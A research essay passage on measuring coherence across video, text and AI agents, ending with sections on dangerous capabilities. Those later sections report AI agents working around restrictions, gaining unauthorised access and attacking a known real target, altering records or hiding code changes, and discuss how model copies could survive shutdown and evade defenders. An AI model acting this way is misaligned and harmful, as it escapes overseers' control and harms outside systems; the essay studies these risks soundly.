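The second correlation, 0.36, is much too uncertain to support that conclusion by itself. Only six models took the planning test, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.91. Video quality is also a broader property than coherence. The benchmark's score for subject consistency is closer to coherence and has a correlation of about 0.58 with the six models' average planning success, but that figure is just as uncertain. All six models planned badly, which is better evidence of a gap. The best, WoW, succeeded on about a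 fifth of attempts at each of two tasks, while a model trained to control the robot directly succeeded on 77% and 66%.

Combining both abilities in one network doesn't guarantee they will match. *Unison* (2026) tested models that both interpret and generate images, and found that a model could be good at either without the two being consistent. *ZimaBlue* (2026), on models that produce video and robot actions together, points out that predicting a scene and correcting a movement naturally happen on different timescales. Such a model could have a long horizon for one and a short horizon for the other.

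The tests are also brief by the standards of agents. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a "long-horizon" video lasts 300 frames, or 20 seconds.

Few researchers have built tests that could show whether there is one bottleneck or several. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 160 benchmarks and found only four that turn a model's predictions into actions and score the result, and only 11 that directly compare robots that use predictions with robots that don't. No published experiment appears to have measured coherence in video, text and agency within a single model, so nobody has tested the shared-bottleneck claim directly.

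### Shared progress

Coherent video and agents' time horizons have both grown quickly. The table sets some of the main results side by side.

| Period | Length of coherent video | Agents' 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Around early 2025 | Up to 1 minute (Genie 2) | About 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| August 2025 | Several minutes (Genie 3) | About 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) |
| Early 2026 | Up to 12 hours (LoL) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
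| Later in 2026 | Up to 10 minutes in joined segments (A2RD) | Up to 27 hours |

The two 12-hour figures from early 2026 match only by coincidence. One is how long a video plays, and the other is how long a professional would need for a task.

The video results can't establish a growth rate, because the rate depends on which systems one compares. From Sora's one minute in February 2024 to LoL's 12 hours, video length doubled every 2.4 months. If the endpoint is instead the 250 seconds of Stable Video Infinity, the doubling time is about 10 months. From Phenaki's two minutes in October 2022 to A2RD's ten, it is more than 18 months. METR's estimated doubling times for agents, 3.6 months recently and seven months over the longer term, fall within this range, but the range is so wide that the comparison shows little more than that both have improved.

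METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides a better comparison. It estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks and for Tesla's self-driving system. The table gives its results as of July 2025.

| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
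| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but levels differed, with computer use about two years behind software. Part of that gap may have nothing to do with coherence. An error analysis for one computer-use benchmark attributed 75% of the failures examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. The estimates are also rough, since many of the benchmarks had no human timings and some published only an overall score. In those cases, METR had to assume how steeply success falls with task length.

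Questions about videos didn't fit the pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that decline and calculated that accuracy would stay above 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. Irrelevant footage didn't seem to explain the slow decline. When METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions labeled with the length of the relevant footage, accuracy fell by only about 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of that length, which was indistinguishable from no effect.

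METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps, because a question about an hour of footage may still depend on only a few moments. This fits the definition of horizon as a number of dependent steps. But the result is about understanding video, and length may matter much more for generating it, because the model has to keep the whole hour consistent.

### Why a common trend proves little

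Any two things that grow steadily over the same years will be correlated. If the length of coherent video doubled every ten months and agents' horizons doubled every seven, both would be straight lines on a logarithmic chart and would be perfectly correlated, even if they had no common cause. More computing power, larger budgets and better chips could produce the same result by improving each separately.

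Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. It gives METR's time horizons as an example. They cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

One way to reduce the problem is to subtract the trend and check whether models that are unusually good for their date on one test are also unusually good on another. Krakauer did this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) with 19 language models and five benchmarks. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark. If only the date connected them, the benchmarks with the lowest and highest percentages would have a correlation of about 0.58. The average correlation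 between benchmarks was actually 0.82, and it was still 0.71 after Krakauer removed the trends.

These scores therefore share something besides a trend over time, which researchers usually call a general capability factor. This is the single number per model that explains as much of the variation across benchmarks as possible. In Krakauer's data, it explained 90% of the variation before the time trends were removed and 77% afterwards. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a factor that explained 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same tendency of scores to vary together to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale.

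*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a less certain result from 96 configurations of recent models on 12 benchmarks. Adjusting for release date reduced the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty range for that change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the data can't show how much of the factor reflects the passage of time. The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are better.

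A general factor could make text and agents improve together even if they share no problem with long sequences. A model that knows more and reasons better makes fewer mistakes at each step, whether it is writing a report or repairing a program. The argument is weaker still for video, because these analyses compare language models, and most video generators are separate models that are not given the same tests. If the two kinds of model improve together, the cause may be something their developers have in common, such as chips, money and published methods.

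Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

The variation that the general factor leaves unexplained offers a hint of the contingent world. Epoch AI found a weaker second pattern in which models that did unusually well on agentic tasks tended to do worse on questions about videos and on some very hard mathematics. Claude models were at one end and OpenAI's at the other, which fits Anthropic's focus on agents that write code. The pattern was only borderline significant, and it concerns understanding video, not generating it. But it is the opposite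 of what one would expect if a single bottleneck limited performance on both agentic tasks and video.

If video and agents have separate bottlenecks, a sudden improvement in video would mostly be evidence that developers had invested in video. If they share one, it would also be some evidence about agents, but forecasters could learn more by testing the agents.

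## How could coherence be compared across video, text and agents?

Testing whether video, text and agents share a bottleneck would require a common scale for coherence. Length does not provide one, because seconds of video, words of text and agents' tool calls can't be converted into one another. Even within one medium, length can be measured in different units, so a five-second clip can count as 81 frames or seven chunks.

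Human working time is no better as a common measure outside the tasks it was designed for. *Beyond pass@1* estimates that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need four to eight tool calls, while programming tasks that take a person equally long need 15 to 25. The average score, with partial credit, fell from 0.90 on the shortest programming tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

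The time a human would need to make a video shot is barely meaningful as a measure of coherence. A one-minute walk through a house takes one minute to film with a phone, but an animator might need months to draw it. Neither figure measures how many details have to match when the camera comes back to the kitchen.

Rates and ratios are more promising, because the unit can cancel out. The table shows how researchers could compute six measures in each medium.

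| Measure | Video | Long text | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length until the first serious error | Seconds until a person or place changes without a reason | Words until the first contradiction | Actions until a mistake that would spoil the task |
| Survival curve | Share of videos with no such error yet, at each length | Same for stories | Same for runs |
| Late quality against early quality | Image quality of the same view, early and late | Ratings of similar scenes, early and late | Accuracy on the same small job, early and late |
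| Recovery after a planted error | Change an object in the stored frames | Change a fact in the draft | Change a figure in the agent's notes |
| Consistency on return | Turn the camera away and back | Make a later chapter depend on an earlier fact | Set a job that depends on an earlier decision |
| Success on all of k runs (pass^k) | All k videos from one prompt pass | All k stories pass | All k runs pass |

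### Errors, survival and decline

The length until the first serious error is the easiest measure to explain. Sinha and colleagues use a version of it for text, defining horizon length as the first step at which fewer than half of runs are still free of mistakes. The measure ignores recovery, so an agent that misreads a delivery date and soon corrects itself scores no better than one that closes its business. People also have to agree on which errors are serious. And if most videos reach the end of a 60-second test without a serious error, the result shows only that the typical length is more than 60 seconds.

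A survival curve keeps more information, and its shape can be compared across systems without converting seconds of video into tool calls. Researchers can divide every length by the length at which half the runs have failed, so that each system's curve passes through 50% at 1. If the hazard rate is constant, 25% of runs survive to 2. If 35% of videos but only 10% of agent runs survive that long, errors follow different patterns over time in the two.

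A mix of easy and hard tasks can bend the curve in the same way, as it can with METR's data. Missing runs can distort it too. In a trial for *Beyond pass@1*, free accounts reached their daily quota after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated the models' success rates by up to 15%.

Researchers already commonly compare late quality with early quality in video, but recent papers disagree on how. *MovieRoll* (2026) takes the absolute difference in score between the first and last 15% of a video. A video whose quality goes from 70 to 40 and back to 70 would get a perfect drift score of zero, as would one that is equally bad throughout. *LongTake* (2026) acknowledges this weakness, and also reports the signed difference because an absolute value treats improvement as drift. *Speculative Forcing for Efficient Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) uses the standard deviation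 of quality across two-second segments, which would detect the dip in the middle but also can't distinguish improvement from decline.

*LongForcing* (2026) measures drift by comparing each second of a one-minute video with that video's early frames, counting only deterioration. Using 321-frame videos instead of 81-frame videos as supervision in training lowered the drift score at 59 seconds from 67.5 to 31.9. In interactive worlds, the score fell less, from 64.8 to 49.0. The paper assesses quality and motion separately because a video that starts badly has less room to get worse.

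For text and agents, the difficulty is finding comparable early and late samples. The last chapter of a novel has more plot threads to resolve than the first, and an agent's later jobs may be harder. A fair comparison would be to give an agent the same small job, such as checking an invoice against an order, on day 5 and day 300.

### Returning to an earlier place or fact

Consistency on return is closest to the everyday meaning of coherence. Si and colleagues' camera test measures it in video. The equivalent for an agent running a shop would be to check whether it applies a policy it wrote months ago when an employee is late. The natural score is the share of returns that are consistent, so a system gets no credit for extra length that includes no returns.

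The distance between a fact and the point where it comes up again still matters. In *Lost in Stories*, Li and colleagues found that geographical contradictions came, on average, 31% of a story's length after the original fact, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. For slips in narrative perspective, the average gap was only 4.7%. A test with short gaps would therefore mostly find perspective slips.

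A system can score well on this measure by making returns rare or vague, so the tester has to choose the returns. The tester also has to know which changes had a good reason.

### Success every time

pass^k is the chance that a system succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. It differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If a system succeeds in c of n trials, the usual estimate is the number of ways to choose k trials from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all of them:

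pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Its pass@8 is 100%, but its pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* describes the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The formula is right on average, but with ten trials it gives 0% for seven successes, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. A useful estimate of pass^k needs many more trials than k, or an average over many tasks.

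An average success rate can hide differences between tasks. *Beyond pass@1* cites an earlier result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks on one attempt, but only 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had a 61% chance of success, the agent would have completed only about 2% of them on all eight attempts, so it must have been nearly certain to succeed on some tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. Tasks it never solves suggest a missing ability, while slips matter on tasks it sometimes solves.

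*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest set of measures for agents. Its twelve metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to faults and rewording, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and the harm it does when it breaks a rule. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task.

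An agent that always fails scores 1 on this formula, the same as one that always succeeds. This may partly explain why smaller models often looked at least as consistent as larger ones. With the study's five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2, not 0.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Reliability gains were moderate on customer-service tasks and tiny on GAIA, a test of general assistants. Each benchmark used a single harness, and the customer-service test had only 26 tasks because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. Still, a rising 50% time horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent will succeed consistently when it repeats the same task.

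pass^k carries over easily to video and text if "success" means having no serious error. Other kinds of consistency do not. An auditor may want an agent to take the same steps each time, but nobody wants eight identical novels.

### A planted-error test

Planting an error lets researchers measure recovery without waiting for natural mistakes. They change one detail in the system's history and leave a correct source that the system could consult. The table describes such a test, using only invented numbers.

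| | Video | Long text | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | A chunk | A scene | An action |
| Planted error | A red door is blue in the stored frames | A girl of nine is eight in the draft | Stock of 40 is 60 in the notes |
| Correct source | Reference image | Outline | Inventory tool |
| New errors in 2,000 correct steps | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Error rate, e | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Repairs in 1,000 erroneous steps | 20 | 40 | 270 |
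| Recovery rate, r | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Predicted chance of being correct at step 20 | 72% | 87% | 90% |
| Predicted chance of being correct at step 100 | 51% | 80% | 90% |
| Predicted chance of no error in 100 steps | 13% | 37% | 5% |

The error rate comes from ordinary runs and the recovery rate from runs with a planted error. In the two-state model, a system that starts out correct is correct after t steps with probability

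c(t) = r/(r+e) + e/(r+e) · (1 − e − r)^t

For the video model, r/(r+e) is 0.5 and 1 − e − r is 0.96. After 20 steps, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96^20, or 72%. By step 100, the second term is almost zero.

The invented agent makes the most errors and is the least likely to finish without one, yet it is correct most often because it soon checks its inventory. When errors can't be undone, the last row matters more than the one above it.

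The long-run value, r/(r+e), is the best candidate here for a common scale. If video researchers counted half-chunks as steps, e and r would both roughly halve and the ratio would stay the same. But the chance of completing 100 steps without an error would change, because 100 half-chunks cover half as much video.

The ratio is undefined when both estimated rates are zero, as they were for Qwen3-8B, which made no natural counting mistakes in Serval's ledger and never repaired the planted one by itself. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, most models did nearly as well as usual. But a tool failure usually produces an error message, which a wrong number in an agent's notes does not.

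### When the prediction fails

The forecast assumes that both rates stay constant. Suppose that the text system's error rate rises from 0.01 to 0.04 after step 50, perhaps because the draft no longer fits in its context. At step 50 the system is correct about 82% of the time, as predicted. By step 100 it is correct about 50% of the time, instead of the predicted 80%. A 20-step test could not have detected this change, however many runs it included.

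The planted error may raise the error rate through self-conditioning. The two-state model would then no longer hold, because e would depend on how many errors the system has already made. To detect this, researchers can compare the number of new, unrelated errors in runs with and without a planted error. If stories with the girl's wrong age contain more mistakes about other characters, the forecast for longer stories is too optimistic.

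Mittal may have found a real case of a changing hazard rate. In the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and agents rarely recovered from an error. Mittal concludes that the hazard rate rises during a run. That follows only if the accuracy figure ignores inherited errors, as Sinha and colleagues' figure does. If a step counts as wrong whenever it builds on a wrong balance, accuracy would fall even at a constant hazard rate, because more runs would contain an uncorrected mistake over time.

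Researchers could plant errors early and late to see whether recovery changes with length. They could also fit the rates on the first 20 steps and check the forecast at step 50 before trusting it at step 100. In the invented example, the forecast would pass that check and still fail, so a short test can't fully replace a long one.

### Outputs that leave nothing to contradict

A video that stops moving can score well on VBench's consistency measures, and *TempoMaster* (2025) notes that VBench's smooth-motion score also favours videos with little movement. FramePack's videos move little, and people rated their motion much lower than its VBench score suggested. *Speculative Forcing* leaves out VBench's flicker score when testing an interactive model, because deliberate camera movement also changes the pixels.

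A text can have few contradictions simply because it is short or bland. In *Lost in Stories*, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 0.09 detected errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories averaged 1,241 words and GPT-5's 9,050. Li and colleagues therefore report errors per 10,000 words, which gives 0.711 for GPT-4o and 0.113 for GPT-5.

They also rank stories by words/(1 + errors), which rewards length directly. A 10,000-word story with one contradiction ties with a flawless one of 5,000 words, so padding can offset a mistake. Neither formula accounts for how many facts a story establishes. A story that never mentions an age, a date or a street name has an advantage because it has few details to contradict. Dividing errors by the number of facts that come up again would remove that advantage.

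Agents can also appear consistent by doing little. The models that were inactive for most of Bottleneck Labs' business test produced very few contradictions during that time.

### Judges that miss errors

Long outputs take so long to check that researchers often use another AI model to judge them. Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *SLVMEval*, using videos up to almost three hours long. They damaged a few clips in each video and asked the judges whether the original or the damaged version was better, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

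| Damage | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced backgrounds | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| Clips moved out of order | 50.3% | 86.6% |
| Clips removed | 51.3% | 84.7% |
| Moving clips frozen into stills | 35.3% | 95.9% |

The result for frozen clips is partly due to the set-up. GPT-5 received only the middle frame of each clip, and the frozen version repeated that same frame, so GPT-5 had almost no evidence of motion. The middle frames did preserve the order of the clips, but GPT-5 still couldn't tell which version was in the right order. Accuracy tended to fall as videos got longer, but the trend was not statistically significant.

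AI judges of long text are also unreliable. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared them with experts on texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. Agreement averaged 56% across 32 combinations of model and instructions, and the best combination reached 67%. One judge gave 9.26 to a long chemistry answer that barely addressed the question, while the human score was 5.87. When the order of two creative texts was reversed, GPT-4o-mini contradicted its own verdict on 79% of pairs and Kimi K2.6 on 11%.

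Longer texts were harder to judge in some datasets but not in others. Having a definite reference to check against helped most, raising agreement from 55% to 82% when judging whether a final answer was correct. This favours tests with planted errors and chosen returns, because the tester knows the right answer in advance.

Li and colleagues tested their contradiction checker on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. It found 55% of them, while two professional novelists found fewer than a fifth, so human reading is a poor standard either way. The checker also reported 72 errors that nobody had planted, or 0.36 per story. Some may have been real contradictions that the model writing the stories added by accident. But most models in the main comparison averaged fewer than 0.4 detected errors per story, so false alarms could account for much of the difference between them.

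*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a judge's known error rates to correct the estimate of how many chapters are flawed. In the simplest version, if a judge flags a share f of all chapters, including a share a of the flawed ones and a share b of the good ones, the true share of flawed chapters is (f − b)/(a − b). For example, if the judge flags 16% of chapters, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.05, then 20% are flawed.

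The correction can fail in long outputs if the judge becomes less accurate as the text gets worse. Suppose 20% of chapters are flawed in the first half of a book and 40% in the second, while the share of flawed chapters the judge catches falls from 60% to 30%. With no false alarms, the judge flags 12% of chapters in both halves, so its results don't show the decline. The paper allows for error rates that vary between groups of outputs, but someone has to measure them separately for late chapters.

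A check that compares only neighbouring pieces can also miss slow drift. Shaulov and colleagues' video system reacts when a chunk differs from the previous one by much more than usual. If saturation rises by 1% with every chunk, no single change is unusual, yet after 50 chunks the colours are 64% more saturated. Comparing each chunk with the opening would reveal the change.

Automatic measures of confusion in agents have similar gaps. *Beyond pass@1* measures the variety of an agent's last five tool calls as entropy and flags a sudden rise. The strongest models triggered this flag most often, in up to 19% of runs, which the paper attributes to their more ambitious strategies. An agent that keeps repeating the same call has zero entropy, so the measure would miss one of the most familiar kinds of breakdown.

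### Harnesses, budgets and tasks that come apart

An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. In *Beyond pass@1*, giving agents a notepad whose contents they saw at every turn didn't improve long-task scores for any of the ten models, and lowered them for most. The harness also stopped a run after 120,000 input tokens, or when an agent repeated the same call three times within six steps. Such limits save money, but they mostly affect long tasks, and stopping a looping agent hides whether it would have recovered.

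Time limits can change a ranking. Hunyuan hy4, whose steps are slow, came fourth in Li and colleagues' three-hour *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* but would have come ninth with a one-hour limit. A limit on steps would favour hy4, and a limit on spending would produce another order. The team also had to fix three faults in its own set-up that had prevented some tasks from producing a score. A careless reader could have mistaken these missing scores for failures by the agents.

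Partial credit captures real progress, but it can also reward work that needs no coherence. On 30 of the benchmark's tasks, the average score was 0.22 with all-or-nothing marking and 0.65 with partial credit. If a task has ten unrelated parts and an agent gets each right 90% of the time, it averages 90% with partial credit, as it would with any number of parts, but completes the whole task only 35% of the time. Neither number measures coherence, because the parts don't depend on each other.

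Only the part of a score that depends on what came before can measure coherence. A simple control is to split the task into parts and give each one to a fresh copy of the system that has seen none of the others. If ten fresh copies do as well as one continuous run, the task amounts to ten short tasks and doesn't measure coherence. The same control works for a novel's chapters or a video's shots.

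## Which dangerous capabilities need long coherence?

Progress in coherence helps forecast a danger only if the danger depends on coherence. One way to check is to imagine splitting the harmful project among fresh copies of a model. If a thousand short runs that share no information could do as much harm as one run lasting months, a short time horizon gives little reassurance.

The need for long coherence differs for each of the main dangerous capabilities: automating AI research, running long cyber operations, acquiring money and computing power, self-maintenance outside the developer's control, and pursuing a hidden aim.

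### Thresholds in safety frameworks

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which state which model capabilities would call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The table gives thresholds for AI research from several versions of these frameworks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the newest threshold.

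| Framework | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A checkpoint at a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("Critical") | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
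| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI |

Only the 2024 checkpoint sets a task length, and METR's latest estimates for public models are well past it. OpenAI's "several months" refers to how long the faster progress must last, not how long one model must work alone. A developer could cross that threshold, or Anthropic's newest one, with a very large number of short runs. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed long-range autonomy as a subject for research but set no threshold for it.

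### Automating AI research

A system that replaced a whole research team would need long coherence. It would have to choose a direction, run experiments for months and change course when the results were disappointing. Speeding up an existing team requires much less coherence, because people can give the system one task at a time and check the result.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR objected that the argument did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before automating it fully. It also criticised the staff survey behind the argument, which had a small sample and counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

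The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, also had faults that more endurance alone would not fix. hugobowne's page *METR*, part of a set of notes on the model, describes a test on an unpublished machine-learning problem. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, work that would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. Opus 4.6 had found two. But Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

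The best evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

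The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because the earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

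Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to explain progress as a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit that explanation.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. If the contributions are additive, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

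Redactions limit what outside readers can conclude from the assessment. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR describes the missing evidence in general terms and adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers can examine the index but cannot judge the removed evidence for themselves. METR also reports finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but readers cannot check this because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis too.

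It is disputed whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it has. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic later wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

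Tests of single tasks would have been a poor guide to all this. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August report acknowledged that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, so they no longer registered improvements. People were still in charge of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it. Each now contributes about eight times as many lines a day, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. If METR is right, research at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed without any model that could run a research programme alone.

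### Long cyber operations

Breaking into a large network depends more directly on coherence, because each step needs the access or information that earlier steps gained. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. With the same token budget, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%, so the token budget explains part of what looks like a limit on coherence.

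In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, with an average of 22 steps. If every step had the same chance of success, finishing 30% of the time would imply an average of about 18 steps. The model's higher average may mean that a few hard steps near the end stopped it, though ten attempts are too few to be sure. Stronger models have come out since. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, which makes a long operation much easier.

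The reason is that defenders limit retries. Suppose an operation has ten stages, and each attempt at a stage succeeds 80% of the time. With one attempt per stage, the operation succeeds about 11% of the time. With unlimited retries, it eventually succeeds. If retries are allowed but each failed attempt carries a 20% chance that someone notices and shuts the operation down, it succeeds about 61% of the time. A harness can therefore make up for unreliable steps, but less well when defenders can notice the failures. An attacker who has to stay hidden needs higher accuracy at each step than the same attacker would need in a test.

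AI models have already harmed real systems without a long operation of this kind. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic stressed in its own analysis that the models' behaviour was narrow. Each incident involved one copy of Claude, which kept to its assigned exercise, never tried to hide its actions and in some cases tried to stop.

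That account is reassuring only about intent. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked it.

### Money, computing power and self-maintenance

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) covers both dangers. It breaks autonomous replication into obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them on new computers and staying there. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, succeeded on more than half the tasks at least once in ten attempts. Models could rent computers from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

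Those two weaknesses are very different. A human accomplice could pass an identity check in minutes, but keeping a system running is open-ended work. Bills fall due, software breaks and providers close accounts, and a single missed payment could shut the system down. Of all the dangers here, this one most closely resembles *Vending-Bench*.

The results are from early 2025, when the leading models had a time horizon of about an hour, and success on separate components did not show that a model could chain them together. One success in ten attempts at a component is also a lenient standard for a project that has to continue after its failures.

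Earning money honestly seems to need a lot of coherence as well as other abilities, since the agents that ran real businesses in late 2026 all lost money. Getting money dishonestly may need much less coherence, because a fraud can consist of many separate attempts, most of which fail. A search for unprotected computers can work the same way.

In self-maintenance too, having many copies of a model can substitute for the endurance of any one copy. If a copy has a 10% chance of being shut down each month, it has a 28% chance of lasting a year. With ten such copies, the chance that at least one lasts the year is 96%, even if they never help each other. This assumes that shutdowns are independent. A single provider or a coordinated response could remove all ten at once, and to survive that, the copies would need to adapt, which requires coherence.

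### A hidden aim

A model could pursue a secret goal for months without keeping a plan in its context, because a tendency acquired in training is in the weights and every new run starts with it. A model that acted on such a tendency in 1% of a thousand unrelated sessions would do so about ten times, with no memory of the other occasions. Pursuing a secret goal would be the most demanding case for coherence if the model had to keep a plan in its context the whole time.

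The runs could not easily build on one another. A plan whose steps depend on earlier ones needs some record of them, which people could find. Consistency between runs may therefore be the kind of coherence that matters most for this danger, and time horizons do not measure it.

Anthropic (2025) defines the danger similarly. In a pilot report on its summer 2025 models, it described sabotage risk as the risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes, and argued that this risk was not significant for those models. A model can take such an action without carrying out a long operation.

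Some case studies by Anthropic involve actions that are themselves brief, such as an agent altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript or coaching a person who was acting for it. Anthropic collected these cases so that testers could measure similar failures. The cases don't show how often models do such things in ordinary use.

hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's checks of Mythos Preview found no long-horizon strategic deception, and found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This is good evidence against frequent and clumsy deception, but weaker evidence against rare deception that a model carefully conceals.

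### Harm without a long plan

A person who already has a dangerous project may need only one answer from a model, and then does all the sustained work themselves. In such cases the risk from the model depends on what information it can provide and whether it refuses, and hardly at all on its time horizon.

An agent can also do harm on its own in a few actions. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some of US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, which Fortune covered that month, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved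 murders, and the police marked it as spam.

Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025, and sending one form takes hardly any coherence. A forecaster who watched only for long autonomous projects would have missed this whole category of incident. Most of these incidents don't look like confusion, though, because an agent that gets round a restriction to finish its job is pursuing the goal it was given quite steadily for a few minutes.

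### The Hot Mess of AI

A different argument is that long tasks may make AI failures less purposeful. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observed that people who fear misaligned AI usually imagine a "supercoherent" system that directs everything it does towards one wrong goal. People are intelligent but have conflicting and changing aims, so intelligent machines may too.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by running a model on the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error in two:

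error = bias² + variance

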